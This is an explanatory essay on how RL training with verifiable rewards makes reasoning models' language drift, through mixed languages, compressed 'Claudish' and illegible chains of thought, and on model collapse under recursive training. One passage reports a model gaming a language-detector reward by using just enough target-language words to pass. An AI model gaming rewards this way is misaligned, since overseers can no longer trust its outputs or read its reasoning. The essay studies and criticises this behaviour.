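*DeepSeek-R1* documents one of the earliest cases. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for reaching the right answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the correct tags. A KL penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from a reference model, but its coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the drift but not limit its total size.

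The model's answers grew longer, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often as at the start of training, though longer answers alone would account for some of that increase. These changes did not make the text harder to read, but others did, especially the mixing of English and Chinese within one chain of thought.

For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language:

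$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

The reward is the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so a 200-word chain with 10 Chinese words scores 0.95 when the target is English. To test how this reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward, but kept to one language with it, while doing about as well on mathematics and slightly worse on programming. This small model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the effect on R1-Zero's performance could be different.

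Keeping to one language is also only a rough proxy for readability. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that earned part of its reward by passing an automatic language detector. The model seems to have learned to use just enough of the target language to pass, while its reasoning stayed full of English and Chinese words.

Reasoning can also stop making sense while staying in one language. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found such passages inside otherwise valid reasoning, and removing them made the models perform considerably worse.

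"Claudish", the compressed style of Claude and other coding agents, became a common complaint in 2026. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a translator for it, says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that the style packs complicated relationships into very short statements by using terms from technical fields, such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". A June 2026 post on the blog slhck.info gives the example "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". The post also describes revised reports with headings that call a finding "Retracted", which means nothing to a reader who never saw the first version.

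The blogger suspects that the style gets worse the longer Claude works by itself, and that training on code edits may be to blame. These are one user's guesses, and nobody has established the cause. Claudish also appears in replies to users, not just in reasoning text, so if RLVR is responsible, habits from the reasoning must have spread to the replies, as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

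### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller set out to show what RLVR could do to a model's language in principle. They treat a model $\pi$ as a probability distribution over pairs of a chain of thought $z$ and an answer $y$, given a prompt $x$. If $P_H$ is the distribution of what people would write, the model's drift is

$$LD(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(P_H(z,y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(z,y \mid x))\big]$$

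Drift is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and is large when the model hardly ever writes what people would. Any sequence of models counts as an RLVR run if the expected reward never falls from one model to the next, and as an SFT run if the average loss on the training text never rises.

**Theorem 1: drift under RLVR has no upper limit.** For any starting model, the largest possible drift over all RLVR runs is infinite:

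$$\sup LD(\pi_n^{RLVR}) = \infty$$

The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the reasoning people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Mixing a growing proportion of this model into the starting model gives a sequence of models whose reward never falls, so the sequence counts as an RLVR run, but the probability of ordinary reasoning shrinks towards zero.

**Theorem 2: drift under SFT does have a limit.** For any starting model and training text, there is a finite number $\gamma$ such that

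$$LD(\pi_n^{SFT}) \leq \gamma$$

The loss on the training text can't rise, so the model must keep giving that text a reasonable probability. Because the text is a fixed distance from human language, this limits how far the model can drift from it.

**Theorem 3: a limit on drift is also a limit on reward.** For every limit $\epsilon$, there is a looser limit $\delta > \epsilon$ that allows a higher expected reward:

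$$\max_{LD(\pi) \leq \delta} \mathcal{R}(\pi) > \max_{LD(\pi) \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

The policy with the highest reward always gives the right answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so this policy assigns zero probability to some of what people write, which makes its drift infinite. A model with finite drift can therefore always get slightly more reward by moving towards this policy.

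### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 1 shows that RLVR permits unlimited drift, but not that it is likely. The proof uses the worst path among those that never lower the reward. Real training reinforces only answers the model has sampled, so the model would have to write bizarre reasoning before training could make it common. Sullivan and Koller accept this point and note that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model, as *RL's Razor* found.

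The limit in Theorem 2 is finite but can be very large. It depends on the largest ratio of a whole solution's probability in human language to its probability in the training text. If each token in a 100-token solution is 1.1 times as likely in human language as in the training text, the ratio for the whole solution is $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, and the proof gives a limit of more than 13,000 nats. A limit that large rules out very little in practice. The limit also offers no protection if the training text comes from a model that has already drifted.

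Theorem 3 seems the most worrying, because it appears to prove that readable reasoning must cost accuracy. But part of the result comes from how the definition measures drift. Suppose people solve 40% of a set of problems. A model writes the same solutions that people write, in the same plain English, but it writes the correct ones 99% of the time. Its drift is

$$0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.99} + 0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.01} = 2.1 \text{ nats}$$

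The theorem doesn't prove that readable reasoning has to be less accurate, because its definition of language drift includes being right more often than people are. Under that definition, a model that is right 99.99% of the time has a drift of 4.9 nats, and a model that is always right has infinite drift, even if a person could have written every solution these models produce.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this is still language drift. If a model kept to people's usual reasoning on a problem they usually get wrong, but still gave the right answer, it would be writing a faulty argument with a correct conclusion. Its words must then mean something different from what they mean to people.

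That is true of a model that keeps the faulty arguments, but a model can also improve by writing correct arguments that people seldom find. This counts as drift because it changes the distribution of the model's reasoning. A reader may still have no trouble following the reasoning, since people can often understand a proof they would never have discovered.

A fairer measure of readability would compare the model's correct solutions only with people's correct solutions. If $y^*$ is the right answer, that measure is

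$$D_{KL}(P_H(z \mid x, y^*) \,\|\, \pi(z \mid x, y^*))$$

In the example above, it is zero at every level of accuracy. The theorems assume that people have some chance of writing any text, so human-style solutions that end in the right answer always exist. A policy that wrote only those would earn the full reward with no drift on this measure. The theorem doesn't address the practical obstacles, which are that some of those solutions might reach the right answer by luck and that training might never find the good ones on a hard problem.

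### The experiment on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller also compared RLVR with SFT in practice. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. They ran each method on each model with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

To estimate drift, the researchers tested whether other models could follow the reasoning:

1. Cut each chain of thought off after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
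2. Show the partial text, without the question, to three small chat models.
3. Ask each reader to guess the answer that the writer eventually gave, whether or not it was correct.
4. Plot how often the guesses match against the share of the text shown, and measure the area between the RLVR and SFT curves.

A negative area means the SFT models' reasoning was easier to follow. The areas show direction and relative size, not percentages of answers guessed.

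| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same at matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same kind, RLVR minus SFT | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

The RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma were harder to follow than the SFT versions, but Qwen showed almost no difference. The researchers suggest that Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to discover new behaviour, which led to new wording. If this is right, drift should be worst on problems that are new to a model, which are also the ones developers most want to solve.

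The comparison at matched accuracy makes it unlikely that the SFT models were easier to follow just because they were better at mathematics. But the explanation depends on a single model that didn't drift, Qwen, which differs from the other two in many ways besides its starting accuracy.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with the base models. The SFT models were trained to imitate tidy human solutions, so the gap could mean that SFT made the reasoning clearer, that RLVR made it less clear, or both. The test also favours reasoning that reaches its last calculation early, regardless of how good the English is.

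The readers were models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and no people took part. There is some reason to think the results would also apply to people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), solutions that were easier for small models to check were also easier for people to check, which surprised the researchers.

In one published example of the drift, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The RLVR version of Llama wrote the calculation as "2 - 25 = 23". In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. The RLVR version of Gemma correctly gave Amy 70 friends, but then wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100 and added 20 to get the right answer of 120. Each sentence is easy to read, but the labels no longer match the numbers. The researchers acknowledge that this drift is much milder than "Ear illusions".

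Sullivan and Koller also replaced the three readers with other runs of the same model and training method. RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at following one another than SFT runs were. They conclude that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction, so a model might not be able to follow the reasoning of another model with the same training. But the other runs would also struggle if the text were confusing to any reader. Having each run read its own partial reasoning would help test this. If it did much better than the other runs, that would suggest a private style rather than general confusion.

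### Chance

Odd wording could spread even if it does nothing. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. The size of the update for answer $i$ depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's value, including tokens that contributed nothing. If a meaningless phrase happens to appear in two correct answers and two wrong ones, its total is $2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58 = 2.3$, and training makes it more likely. If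 it appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, its total is zero.

Such accidents are random in direction, but they can still add up to a large change in a model's wording because the reward does nothing to reverse them. Once the model uses one phrasing almost every time, it rarely samples the alternative, so training has little chance to restore it.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, observed this in a small experiment. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Many sentences had two correct forms, one shorter and one longer, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". With no KL penalty and no reward for brevity, the model's preference for the shorter form ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed.

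This is clearer evidence that separate runs can drift in different directions, since the two forms mean the same thing and the reward favoured neither. Both forms are ordinary English, though. Chance is a less satisfying explanation for a phrase like "But forging above", which a model would rarely write in the first place.

### Pressure to be brief

Clark and colleagues were mainly interested in brevity. They think models trained to solve problems in a limited space learn to pack in information, even when this makes the text harder for people to read. To test this, they subtracted a penalty of $\lambda$ per token from the reward, so a form that is $\Delta$ tokens shorter earns $\lambda\Delta$ more reward. As in preference training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy then multiplies the odds of the shorter form by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.04$ and a difference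 of one token, a penalty of 0.01 would move an even split to 56% for the shorter form, and a penalty of 0.1 to 92%.

In the experiment, the model used shorter forms more often as the length penalty grew. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty made it drop an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the two constructions it had practised. People vary more and are more likely to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

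The habit also spread to similar phrases that had not appeared in training, such as "was sure the door was locked". It mostly didn't spread to unrelated constructions. The researchers tested four of these, and only one changed. The model favored "the old house's roof" over "the roof of the old house", but only when there was no KL penalty.

The same researchers looked for signs of compression in nine recent models, including Claude, GPT-5.6 and two open models. They counted features linked to difficulty in reading experiments, such as stacks of three or more nouns and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"). In essays on school assignments, all nine models used more rare word combinations than good student writers did, and more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in a conversation "eating its own tail".

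The researchers then translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which replaced many of the difficult features with ordinary wording. The models could therefore have expressed much the same content more simply. Machine translation favours common phrases in any text, but Llama 3.1's sentences changed much less, so this bias alone doesn't explain the result.

These findings describe Claudish well but don't show where it came from. In the Olmo 3 family, most of the effects were stronger in Instruct than in the base model, and stronger still in Think. Reasoning training could explain this, but Think had also learned to imitate millions of reasoning examples from two other models, which could have had the same effect. The study measured features of the text and did not test how well people understood it. The researchers also couldn't observe how the commercial models were trained, so they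 don't know how much that training pushed the models to be brief.

Brevity does not explain some of the other cases well. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. In Sullivan and Koller's examples, the RLVR version of Llama was often wordier than the SFT version. In one, the RLVR version used three long sentences to work out the price of six pairs of shoes, while the SFT version used two short ones.

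### Useful shorthand

Wording that looks strange to people may help the model. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) argue that switching between Chinese and English may help in this way. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with RLVR, switched languages in 77% of its answers to mathematics problems in Chinese, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model with SFT and preference training but no RLVR. With problems in English, neither model switched in more than 1% of its answers.

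Many of the switches were to English technical terms, such as "undefined", which takes one token, while its two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and can be ambiguous. Other switches looked less useful. When the model was stuck, it sometimes changed language completely and often still failed to solve the problem.

Mixing languages sometimes improved the model's accuracy and sometimes reduced it. When the researchers blocked all English tokens, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on a set of 500 mathematics problems in Chinese but rose on problems from China's college entrance exam, perhaps because the model had seen more problems of that kind in Chinese. A small classifier that predicted when a switch would help raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

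Li and colleagues also examined checkpoints of another model during reinforcement learning. The model mixed languages more as training went on. Its mixed answers earned higher rewards than its single-language answers to the same questions, so GRPO would reinforce mixing.

Their results for DeepSeek's models are harder to explain. R1-Zero mixed languages in 11% of its answers to the Chinese problems, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in 27%, despite its language reward. DeepSeek reported the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest the difference may come from their sampling method, which always picked the most likely token.

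Jose found that removing the meaningless passages hurt performance, which also seems to support the idea of a useful shorthand. But both interventions interrupt a model that has already learned to write in a certain way, so they show that the trained model depends on the text, not that a model trained to write plainly would do worse. Cutting readable passages of the same length would show whether any gap in the reasoning does similar damage. Replacing the strange passages with plain paraphrases, where their meaning can be worked out, would test the wording more directly.

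Sullivan and Koller confirmed that their small models used the reasoning they wrote. When they replaced a model's chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem, the model's original answer became less likely in every run. This shows that the text as a whole affected the answer, but any single phrase could still have been useless.

These explanations can also work together. A phrase might first appear by chance and then become common because it is short or helps the model reason.

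### Does readable reasoning have to be less accurate?

Some evidence suggests that training a model to write more readable solutions can make it less accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, reinforcement learning on correctness alone produced solutions that people with limited time struggled to evaluate. When the researchers also trained the model to write solutions that a smaller model could check, its solutions became easier to read, but it solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correctness. The paper calls this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

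*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for a similar trade-off in existing models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models working on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave unfinished versions to two small models and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the small models (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness.

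Not every model shows that trade-off. Kimi K2 Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and the most helpful reasoning. If we rank the 12 models by their overall accuracy and helpfulness, the correlation is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. Helpfulness was more strongly correlated with length (+0.68). Concise reasoning skipped steps that the small models needed, so the trade-off may have more to do with brevity than with accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether it is inevitable or exists because developers have not trained for legibility.

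Studies appear to disagree about whether controlling the language a model reasons in lowers its accuracy. When *Think Natively* (2025) removed a reward for answering in the user's language, accuracy rose, but the model then answered every question in English. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy. Both results make sense if models reason best in the languages they know best. The lower accuracy with the reward in *Think Natively* would then come from using a weaker language, and requiring plain English would not cause the same loss.

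It may also be possible to separate solving a problem from explaining it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problems unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solutions to make them easier to check. The system's accuracy did not fall, and the researchers judged the rewritten solutions more readable, though they did not measure readability with human evaluators. The first model's own reasoning remains as hard to read as before.

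Newer models don't always write less clearly than older ones. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 measures of difficult wording, and clearly lower on eight. They studied replies to users, not hidden reasoning, and their results can't show what Anthropic changed.

DeepSeek trained the same model with and without its language reward, which comes closest to a direct measurement of how much performance is lost by keeping reasoning readable. The reward caused no clear loss on mathematics and a small loss on programming. But the test covered only the choice of language, and a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still make no sense. Sullivan and Koller expect drift to be worst on problems that are new to a model, but they have not yet tested whether limiting drift on those problems lowers accuracy.

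## What happens to language when models train on their own output?

A model that learns from text written by earlier models also learns their mistakes. If its output then trains the next model, the mistakes can build up even though no reward favours them. Researchers study this recursive training in closed loops, where each model writes the text that trains its successor.

### The first experiments

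*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment in which each model trains on the previous model's output. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next model on these continuations.

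Over the rounds, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled account of Revival architecture. Given the same passage, the fifth-round model listed languages, and the ninth-round model listed black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits.

Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse. A model first loses rare content, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original text and often has much less variety. The later models in their experiments mostly wrote text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced.

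In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured how varied the models' language was. They trained OPT-350M on human text for three tasks, then trained five successors, each on its predecessor's output. The table gives the models' scores as percentages, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Text | Distinct three-word sequences | Sentence structure | Meaning |
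|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries: human | 81.1 | 3.17 | 46.6 |
| First model | 68.5 | 1.65 | 47.2 |
| Sixth model | 49.2 | 0.82 | 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts: human | 75.0 | 4.52 | 40.4 |
| First model | 48.3 | 3.80 | 39.4 |
| Sixth model | 29.5 | 4.10 | 37.1 |
| Stories: human | 70.6 | 4.84 | 43.7 |
| First model | 44.2 | 4.23 | 41.4 |
| Sixth model | 38.6 | 1.96 | 42.5 |

Variety of meaning hardly changed, while sentence structure lost about half its variety in stories and news summaries. The researchers conclude that language declines fastest in creative tasks, but between the first and sixth models, the share of distinct word sequences fell least in stories, by 13%, compared with 28% in news summaries and 39% in abstracts.

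Much of the gap between human and model text already appeared in the first model, which had trained only on human writing, so training on model output can't explain that part. The researchers sampled at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.7 and left out unlikely words, which makes any model's text less varied.

These experiments mix three causes of loss: rare words can drop out of a sample, the sampling settings can favour common words, and the new model can fit its training text badly.

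### Sampling loss

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.001 and the next model learns from 1,000 words. The chance that the word doesn't appear among them is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} = 0.37$$

If the next model sets each word's probability to its share of the training text, a word missing from that text gets a probability of zero and can never return. The surviving words may become more or less common in the next round. Their counts stay the same on average, but any that fall to zero stay there, so the number of lost words grows.

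Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If we expect $\lambda$ copies of a rare word in the first round, the chance of getting none is about $e^{-\lambda}$. If there are $N$ copies, the chance of getting none in the second round is $e^{-N}$. Averaging over the possible values of $N$ gives $e^{-\lambda(1-e^{-1})}$, and repeating the step gives

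$$P(\text{lost by round } k) = e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

| Expected copies in the first round | Lost after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 53% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4% | 42% |
| 20 | almost never | almost never | 3% |

The time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text, so common words last a very long time.

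Real language models lose words less easily than this because they give every token some probability. Many experiments also restart each round from a pretrained model, so a word missing from one round's text can come back.

Some rare forms are grammatically necessary. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes an earlier translation experiment in which the French word "présidentes", the feminine plural of "president", disappeared over repeated rounds of training. The English word "presidents" doesn't show gender, and the translation systems disproportionately chose the masculine, so sampling loss may have been only part of the cause.

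### Sharpening

Many programs sample at a temperature $T$ below 1, which makes likely words more likely. Choosing between two options at temperature $T$ raises their odds to the power $1/T$. If the next model learns the new odds perfectly and the program samples from it in the same way, the odds after $k$ rounds are

$$\text{odds}_k = \text{odds}_0^{\,1/T^k}$$

If a choice starts at 70–30 and the temperature is 0.9, the odds after ten rounds are $(0.7/0.3)^{2.87} = 11.4$ to 1, or about 92 to 8. At 0.7, the temperature Guo and colleagues used for stories, the same choice would become more than 99 to 1 after five rounds. Collecting more text doesn't help, because the text has the wrong proportions.

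*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared sampling methods over nine rounds on Wikipedia text. Its diversity score is high when a text rarely repeats sequences of two to four words, and human text scores 89. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one.

| Model and method | Diversity, start → ninth round | Perplexity on human text |
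|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain sampling | 95 → 100 | 29 → 59 |
| GPT-2, temperature 0.9 | 88 → 25 | 29 → 45 |
| GPT-2, beam search | 17 → 11 | 29 → 78 |
| SmolLM2, plain sampling | 91 → 92 | 13 → 15 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 83 → 24 | 13 → 24 |
| SmolLM2, beam search | 7 → 3 | 13 → 89 |

At a temperature of 0.9, GPT-2's text was about as varied as human text at the start, but its diversity score had fallen 70% by the ninth round. Beam search produced very repetitive text from the beginning. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, so their lists of jackrabbits probably resulted more from choosing the most probable text than from rare words dropping out of a sample.

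Shumailov and colleagues checked whether repetition was causing the collapse by adding a strong penalty on repeated words, and perplexity doubled. This shows that preventing repetition doesn't prevent damage, but the penalty also distorts the model's probabilities and could itself do damage.

### Fitting error

Even with unlimited text and plain sampling, a new model may not reproduce its training text exactly. Suppose each round of training garbles 1% of the good sentences and copies the ones already garbled. After ten rounds, $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of the sentences are garbled. Small preferences also compound. If each round raises the odds of one wording by 10%, ten rounds multiply them by $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$, which turns an even split into 72 to 28.

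Some errors happen only once. If a model can represent only a single bell curve, it will fit data with two humps badly. But its own samples form one hump, so the next model of the same kind can fit them well.

In Drayson and colleagues' experiment, the diversity score of GPT-2's text with plain sampling was already above the human level and rose further, while the text's perplexity doubled. Fitting error probably explains this, because sampling loss and sharpening should both have made the text less varied. A separate score for similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. SmolLM2's similarity score fell only from 91 to 84, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

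A learner's biases can also make language more orderly. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* analyses networks that learn from one another's output and predicts that the data can settle into a stable structure instead of degrading. Seeded iterated learning relied on a similar effect to filter drift out of the translation game. But the prediction comes from linear networks, which are far simpler than language models.

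### Does complex grammar disappear first?

Diversity scores don't show which parts of a language are disappearing. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 linguistic features in five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, every model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them, giving eleven generations of each model, including the original.

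Liu gave each feature a "structural depth", the number of nested grammatical relations it needs. "However" needs none, since a writer can add it to almost any sentence, while a passive needs two. The table shows how the frequency of some of these features changed in GPT-2.

| Feature | Depth | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers ("however", "moreover") | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges ("perhaps", "somewhat") | 0 | +44% |
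| Em dashes | 0 | +29% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +80% |
| Colons | 1 | −65% |
| Adverbial clauses | 2 | +2% |
| Relative clauses | 2 | −28% |
| Irregular past tense | 2 | −52% |
| Passives | 2 | −56% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

Meanwhile, standard measures of complexity rose. Words became 25% longer, sentence trees (diagrams of which words depend on which) became 45% deeper, and the number of different words per 100 rose from 89 to 98. Judged by these scores alone, the writing would seem to have become richer.

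When Liu instead trained GPT-2 on fresh human text in every round, the pattern did not appear, so further training alone doesn't cause it. But the control doesn't separate the effect of recursion from that of the sampling settings, because the human text was not generated with those settings.

Liu's explanation is that a model has to make several correct choices in a row to produce a deep structure. If each choice is correct with probability $p$, the model completes a structure of depth $d$ with probability $p^d$. A model would then produce too few deep structures, the next model would train on fewer examples of them, and the shortage would grow.

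Across all five models, the correlation between depth and rate of loss was 0.54, so depth explains about 29% of the variation in how the features rank. A feature's original frequency was a weaker predictor (0.23). This is some evidence for the theory, but there are several problems with it.

The result for GPT-2 alone is not statistically significant (correlation 0.37, $p = 0.14$), and three shorter reruns gave correlations of 0.09 to 0.18. The results for the other four models are each significant, but only two remain so after a correction for running five tests.

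The large losses are also mostly specific to GPT-2. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks rose by 44% and parentheses by 723%. In the largest model, features of depth 2 fell by only 3% on average and subjunctives rose by 4%, while features of depth 0 rose by 345%. The results from the other models support the weaker claim that simple features tend to become more common relative to complex ones, but not that complex grammar disappears.

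Exclamation marks are an exception to the rule, because they have a depth of 0 but almost vanished from GPT-2's text. Liu argues that they were too rare, at 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, for their use to grow. But hedges were only slightly more common, at 1.16 per 1,000, and their use grew by 44%.

Depth doesn't explain the differences among GPT-2's depth-2 features well either. Relative and adverbial clauses, the clearest examples of nesting, changed least. Most of the biggest losses in the whole set were in punctuation marks.

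### Could the sampling settings explain the lost punctuation?

Liu sampled all the training text with a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. The penalty could suppress punctuation, because "moreover" can replace a second "however" but nothing can replace a second question mark. It could also suppress passives, which reuse words such as "is" and "was". Each model would then learn from text with fewer repeats than its predecessor would have written without the penalty.

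Liu reports the penalty but did not test whether it caused the lost punctuation. The vocabulary scores give some reason to suspect the penalty had an effect, because it is hard to write 100 words of ordinary English with 98 different words when even "the" can hardly appear more than once or twice.

Srivastava trained a small Qwen model on its own output for nine rounds, sampling only from the most likely words, and showed that the same penalty can reverse a result. The order-2 entropy of the model's vocabulary, which is higher when a text uses its words more evenly, rose by 0.47 bits with a penalty of 1.1 and fell by 1.18 bits without it.

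The penalty can't explain everything, though. Srivastava's GPT-2 models had no penalty, and the number of different words per 100 still rose from 75 to 84.

Other sampling settings also affected the results. When Liu used plain sampling for five rounds, complex features (depth 2) still declined faster, falling by 27%, but simple features (depths 0 and 1) each fell by about 11% instead of growing. Rerunning the main experiment with only the penalty removed would show how much of the lost punctuation the penalty caused.

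### Fewer words, used more evenly

Srivastava also tested how the sampling temperature changes the outcome, training GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds at each of eleven temperatures and measuring every resulting model with the same fixed sampler. The table shows the results for five of these temperatures.

| Training temperature | Different words | Order-2 entropy | Perplexity on human text |
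|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −95% | −1.50 bits | 11.6 times the original |
| 0.9 | −87% | −0.89 bits | 7.8 times |
| 1.0 | −43% | +0.94 bits | 3.8 times |
| 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 bits | 8.1 times |
| 1.5 | +248% | +7.25 bits | 109.8 times |

If each model learned perfectly from unlimited text, any temperature below 1 would make it favor likely words more strongly, and any temperature above 1 would make its word choices more even. All the entropies that depend on how evenly the model uses words would therefore fall from one model to the next at temperatures below 1 and rise at temperatures above 1.

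In the experiment, the entropy of order infinity, which depends only on the most common word, began to rise at a temperature of about 0.93. Order 2 followed at 0.96, order 1 at 1.00 and order 0, which depends on the number of different words, at 1.04. Srivastava calls these points Rényi crossings. Between 0.93 and 1.04, a model uses fewer different words but relies less on its most common one.

The more even use of words was probably not an improvement. At a temperature of 1, "the" fell from 4.9% of the words to 1.8%. The ten words that had been most common, all function words such as "the", accounted for the whole rise in order-2 entropy. English prose that uses "the" so rarely is probably ungrammatical, though Srivastava did not test the grammar.

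A developer who tracked only one of these numbers could also mistake damage for recovery. In another set of runs, GPT-2 sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 60% of the probability. Raising the temperature from 1.00 to 1.18 reduced the loss of order-2 entropy from 1.49 to 1.26 bits, but perplexity on human text rose from 11.6 times its original value to 37.3 times.

The crossings came in the same order in a German GPT-2 and in OLMo-2-1B, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters. The Hindi result was less certain because two of the crossings were too close together to separate reliably.

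Training on text sampled at a high temperature can even make a model almost stop writing in its original script. In a Chinese GPT-2 model trained on text sampled at a temperature of 1.5, Chinese characters fell from 84% of the output to 0.05% by the ninth round, and fragments of English replaced them. The cause may be the model's vocabulary, in which only 51 of the 50,257 tokens contain a complete Chinese character. The model has to build most characters from several tokens in the right order, which becomes unlikely when sampling is close to random.

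### Collapse caused by repeated random numbers

Some of the fastest collapses come from reusing the same random seed to sample text. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, trained StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text for three rounds. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 98% to 15% when they used the same seed in every round, but only to 95% when they changed the seed each round.

They used vLLM, a popular program for running language models. At each step, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a batch of texts shares one seed, all the texts get the same random numbers at the same step. A token with probability $p$ and random number $x$ then wins in a share of the texts equal to

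$$e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

If a token has a probability of 10% and draws a random number of 0.1, it is chosen in 41% of the texts, and the next model learns to use it at that rate. If the token draws the same number in the next round, it is chosen in 86% of the texts. In the fastest collapses, one phrase ended up in at least 99% of the texts.

The collapse happens only when texts share random numbers and the same numbers are reused in each round. Giving each text its own seed prevented the collapse in all seven models it had affected. But even with separate seeds, three of the eight models in the study became incoherent within three rounds, while their diversity scores stayed high. This resembles what happened to GPT-2 with plain sampling.

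Shared seeds can't explain Shumailov and colleagues' result, because they generated text with beam search, which doesn't use random numbers. Srivastava's code also drew new random numbers in each round. But Liu and Han found signs of shared seeds in data released from a peer-reviewed study of model collapse in Gemma-2-27B, so some published rates of collapse may be too high.

### From small loops to large models

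Closed loops are good for finding causes because researchers control every text and can change one setting at a time. They are much less useful for predicting how quickly a large commercial model would lose part of its language.

Sampling loss should matter less for common language as the amount of text grows. Liu's models trained on 768,000 tokens per round. A word that appears once in that much text would appear about 1.3 million times in a trillion tokens, so it would almost never drop out by chance. Names, facts and unusual expressions that appear once or twice in the larger collection could still drop out.

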